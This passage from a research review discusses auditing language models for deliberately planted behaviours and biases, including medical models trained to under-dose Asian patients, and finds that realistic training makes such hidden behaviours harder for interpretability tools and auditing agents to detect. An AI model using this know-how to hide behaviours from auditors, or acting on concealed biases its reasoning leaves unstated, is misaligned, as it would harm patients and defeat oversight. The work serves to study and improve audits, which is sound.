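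A more basic limit of model diffing for bias audits is that it can find only what changed between two models. If a hiring model favoured one group by 3 points before its last round of training and still does so afterwards, comparing the two versions won't reveal the bias. Many of the biases people worry about could come from the first and largest stage of training, and there is no useful model from before that stage to compare against.

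### The same behaviour with different training

A white-box tool can reveal much more about one model than another, even when the two behave almost identically. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They made 61 models by planting each behaviour in small open models in seven ways, and adjusted the training until nearly all models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

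Their most realistic method was to alter some of the data that the developers of the model OLMo 2 had originally used to train it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The model therefore learned the planted behaviour along with everything else it learned at that stage, instead of in separate training at the end.

Activation oracles correctly identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% of the time for models with the realistic training. The researchers then had the 61 models teach the behaviour to new models through ordinary answers, and the oracles identified it in these students 16.3% of the time. Some of the original models were probably easy to read because they had learned from oddly written texts, while their students learned from normal-looking answers.

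No simple rule predicted which models' planted behaviours would be hard to find. Earlier researchers had suggested mixing unrelated text into the training data to make planted behaviours less conspicuous. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, this made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two, and about the same in four. Changing only the source of the training data also affected the results, but shuffling the order of the data made little difference, so the variation isn't just noise from training.

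SAEs gave so little signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. The tools that worked usually needed the original model for comparison. The models tested were far smaller than any a company would audit before release, at about a billion parameters, and the planted behaviours were simple.

### Planted bias in medical decisions

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) applied the same idea to biases that could do real harm. Its suite of medical models, published in October 2026, is based on Llama 3.1 8B, and each model has one of three biases. Some models diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis regardless of the evidence, some recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, and others give Asian patients low doses.

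They trained the models on multiple-choice questions with answers but no reasoning, so that any reasoning the models wrote later would be their own. Some examples paired a patient from outside the target group with an unbiased answer, which taught the models to show the bias only for patients in that group. Of 603 candidate models, 163 met the requirements: 61 with the race bias, 59 with the gender bias and 43 with the age bias.

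The auditor was an agent running on Gemma 4 31B. It first saw ten of the model's answers, three of them to questions that could trigger the bias. The researchers balanced these examples so the agent couldn't find the bias just by looking for what the wrong answers had in common. The agent then had up to 15 turns to write its own medical cases or consult a tool. A language model rated its final description of the bias from 1 to 5.

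The agent did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. Three white-box tools helped with the race bias: SAE features, steering towards honesty, and the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that works better in middle layers. Steering lowered the score on the age bias by 0.21 points.

In one case, a model chose the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man. The Jacobian lens returned "Asians" and "ethnicity" along with "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". Without this list, the agent had reported only that the model departed dangerously from the usual standard. When given the list, it concluded that the model's doses were too low, and the agent's average score rose from 3.44 to 4.44.

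In the other case, the patient was taking valproic acid, but the steered model wrote that the drug was lithium. The agent suspected that the model had learned to associate bipolar disorder with lithium, and spent one whole attempt on this idea. It never tested the patient's age, and its average score fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

### Tools that helped where the bias was already visible

The difference between the biases may come from what the models wrote in their reasoning. When a model chose the biased answer, its reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time in the race models. The gender models used the patient's gender 44% of the time, and the age models used age only 9% of the time. Across models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.79 between this rate and the agent's success without white-box tools. (That the two figures are both 0.79 is a coincidence.)

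This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the biases differ on both measures. If every race model ranked above every gender model on each measure, and every gender model above every age model, the overall correlation with these numbers of models would be about 0.88, even if the two measures were unrelated among models with the same bias. So 0.79 could reflect little more than differences between the three biases. The explanation is still plausible, since an agent that reads "as the patient is from Asia" hardly needs to guess.

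White-box tools helped most here with the bias that models mentioned most. This is discouraging for auditors, because the tools should be most valuable for biases that a model leaves out of its reasoning, such as those Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring and loan decisions. The age bias was hard to find by reading the reasoning, and steering made it even harder to find.

Yet the age bias was much larger than the 3.4-point average in Arcuschin and colleagues' audit. To qualify, a model had to choose the aggressive treatment in at least 60% of cases with a young patient and no more than 30% of cases with other patients. Fifty paired cases would be enough to detect a 30-point difference, because the standard error would be about 8 points if 40% of the answers changed. The agent's difficulty was in thinking of age and then testing it on enough cases. Without white-box tools, it used an average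 of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, so it usually stopped long before it could compare many patients.

### Damage from planting a bias

Planting a behaviour in a model can also introduce unintended faults. In AuditBench, the researchers scanned 11,060 of the agent's conversations and found that some models finished their answer and then wrote the user's reply too. This happened because 11.2% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly used a user's message as the text to imitate. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

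Wang and colleagues checked for such damage by comparing each model with the original on general knowledge, conversation, medical accuracy and the style of its reasoning. They also checked whether the average change in each model's internal activity revealed the planted behaviour. DPO preserved more of the original model than imitation did, especially its medical accuracy. Adding ordinary conversations to the training data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models copied the formatting of the added text.

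Their remedy is to move the trained model partway back towards the original. If *W*₀ stands for the original weights and *W*₁ for the weights after training, the new model has the weights

(1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁

With *q* = 1 the model keeps all its training, and with *q* = 0 it returns to the original. In one age-bias model, setting *q* to 0.8 left the bias about as strong and restored some of the lost medical accuracy.

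The researchers then tested whether a model's loss of general abilities changes what an audit finds. They retrained 80 of the Pando models with DPO, keeping each hidden rule. The original models had lost so much of their ability to converse that one gave no reason when asked for an explanation, which puts black-box methods at a disadvantage. The logit lens tended to become better at revealing the rule where retraining restored more general knowledge and ability to converse. For most of the nine methods they compared, performance was not reliably linked to this recovery.

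In 19 models from the *Lottery* suite, the logit lens revealed more about a model's planted behaviour the closer the model was to the original in general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. In the study's own medical models, the Jacobian lens revealed more about race-bias models with better medical accuracy, but less about gender-bias models that conversed better.

These links mostly disappeared once an agent had to use the evidence. Wang and colleagues calculated 30 correlations between a model's condition and the evidence in its reasoning or in the Jacobian lens, and eight remained significant after correction. Of the 60 correlations with the agent's success, only one remained significant. This looks like the tool-to-agent gap again, though the agent's scores are also noisier.

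Realism means different things in the two studies, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Szablewski and colleagues found that behaviours were harder to read when the model had acquired them through more realistic training. In the other study, realism is about whether a model still resembles a normal one in other ways, and the less damaged models in the same suite were easier to read with the logit lens. A model could easily be realistic in one sense and not in the other.

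### How far planted behaviours can be trusted

A tool's success rate on planted behaviours therefore depends on both the behaviour and the training method. White-box tools would have looked moderately useful if AuditBench had included only its easiest models, and harmful if it had included only its hardest. Nobody knows which group is closer to a future model with an unintended fault. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in several ways, and making sure that the versions show the behaviour equally often.

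Results that recur despite such differences deserve more trust. SAE features added little in AuditBench, Pando and the *Lottery* suite, which used different models, behaviours and training methods. The medical models with the race bias are an exception, where the tool's descriptions came from hospital notes, as in the earlier work on race features.

The failures might be partly due to planting. The SAEs in AuditBench, Pando and the medical study were trained on activity from models that did not yet have the planted behaviour. If the later training created a new direction in the model's activity, the SAE would have no feature for it. This problem wouldn't arise with a bias from a model's original training, since the SAE would have learned from activity that already included it. Even so, Ahsan and Wallace had little success removing a naturally occurring bias by ablating race features.
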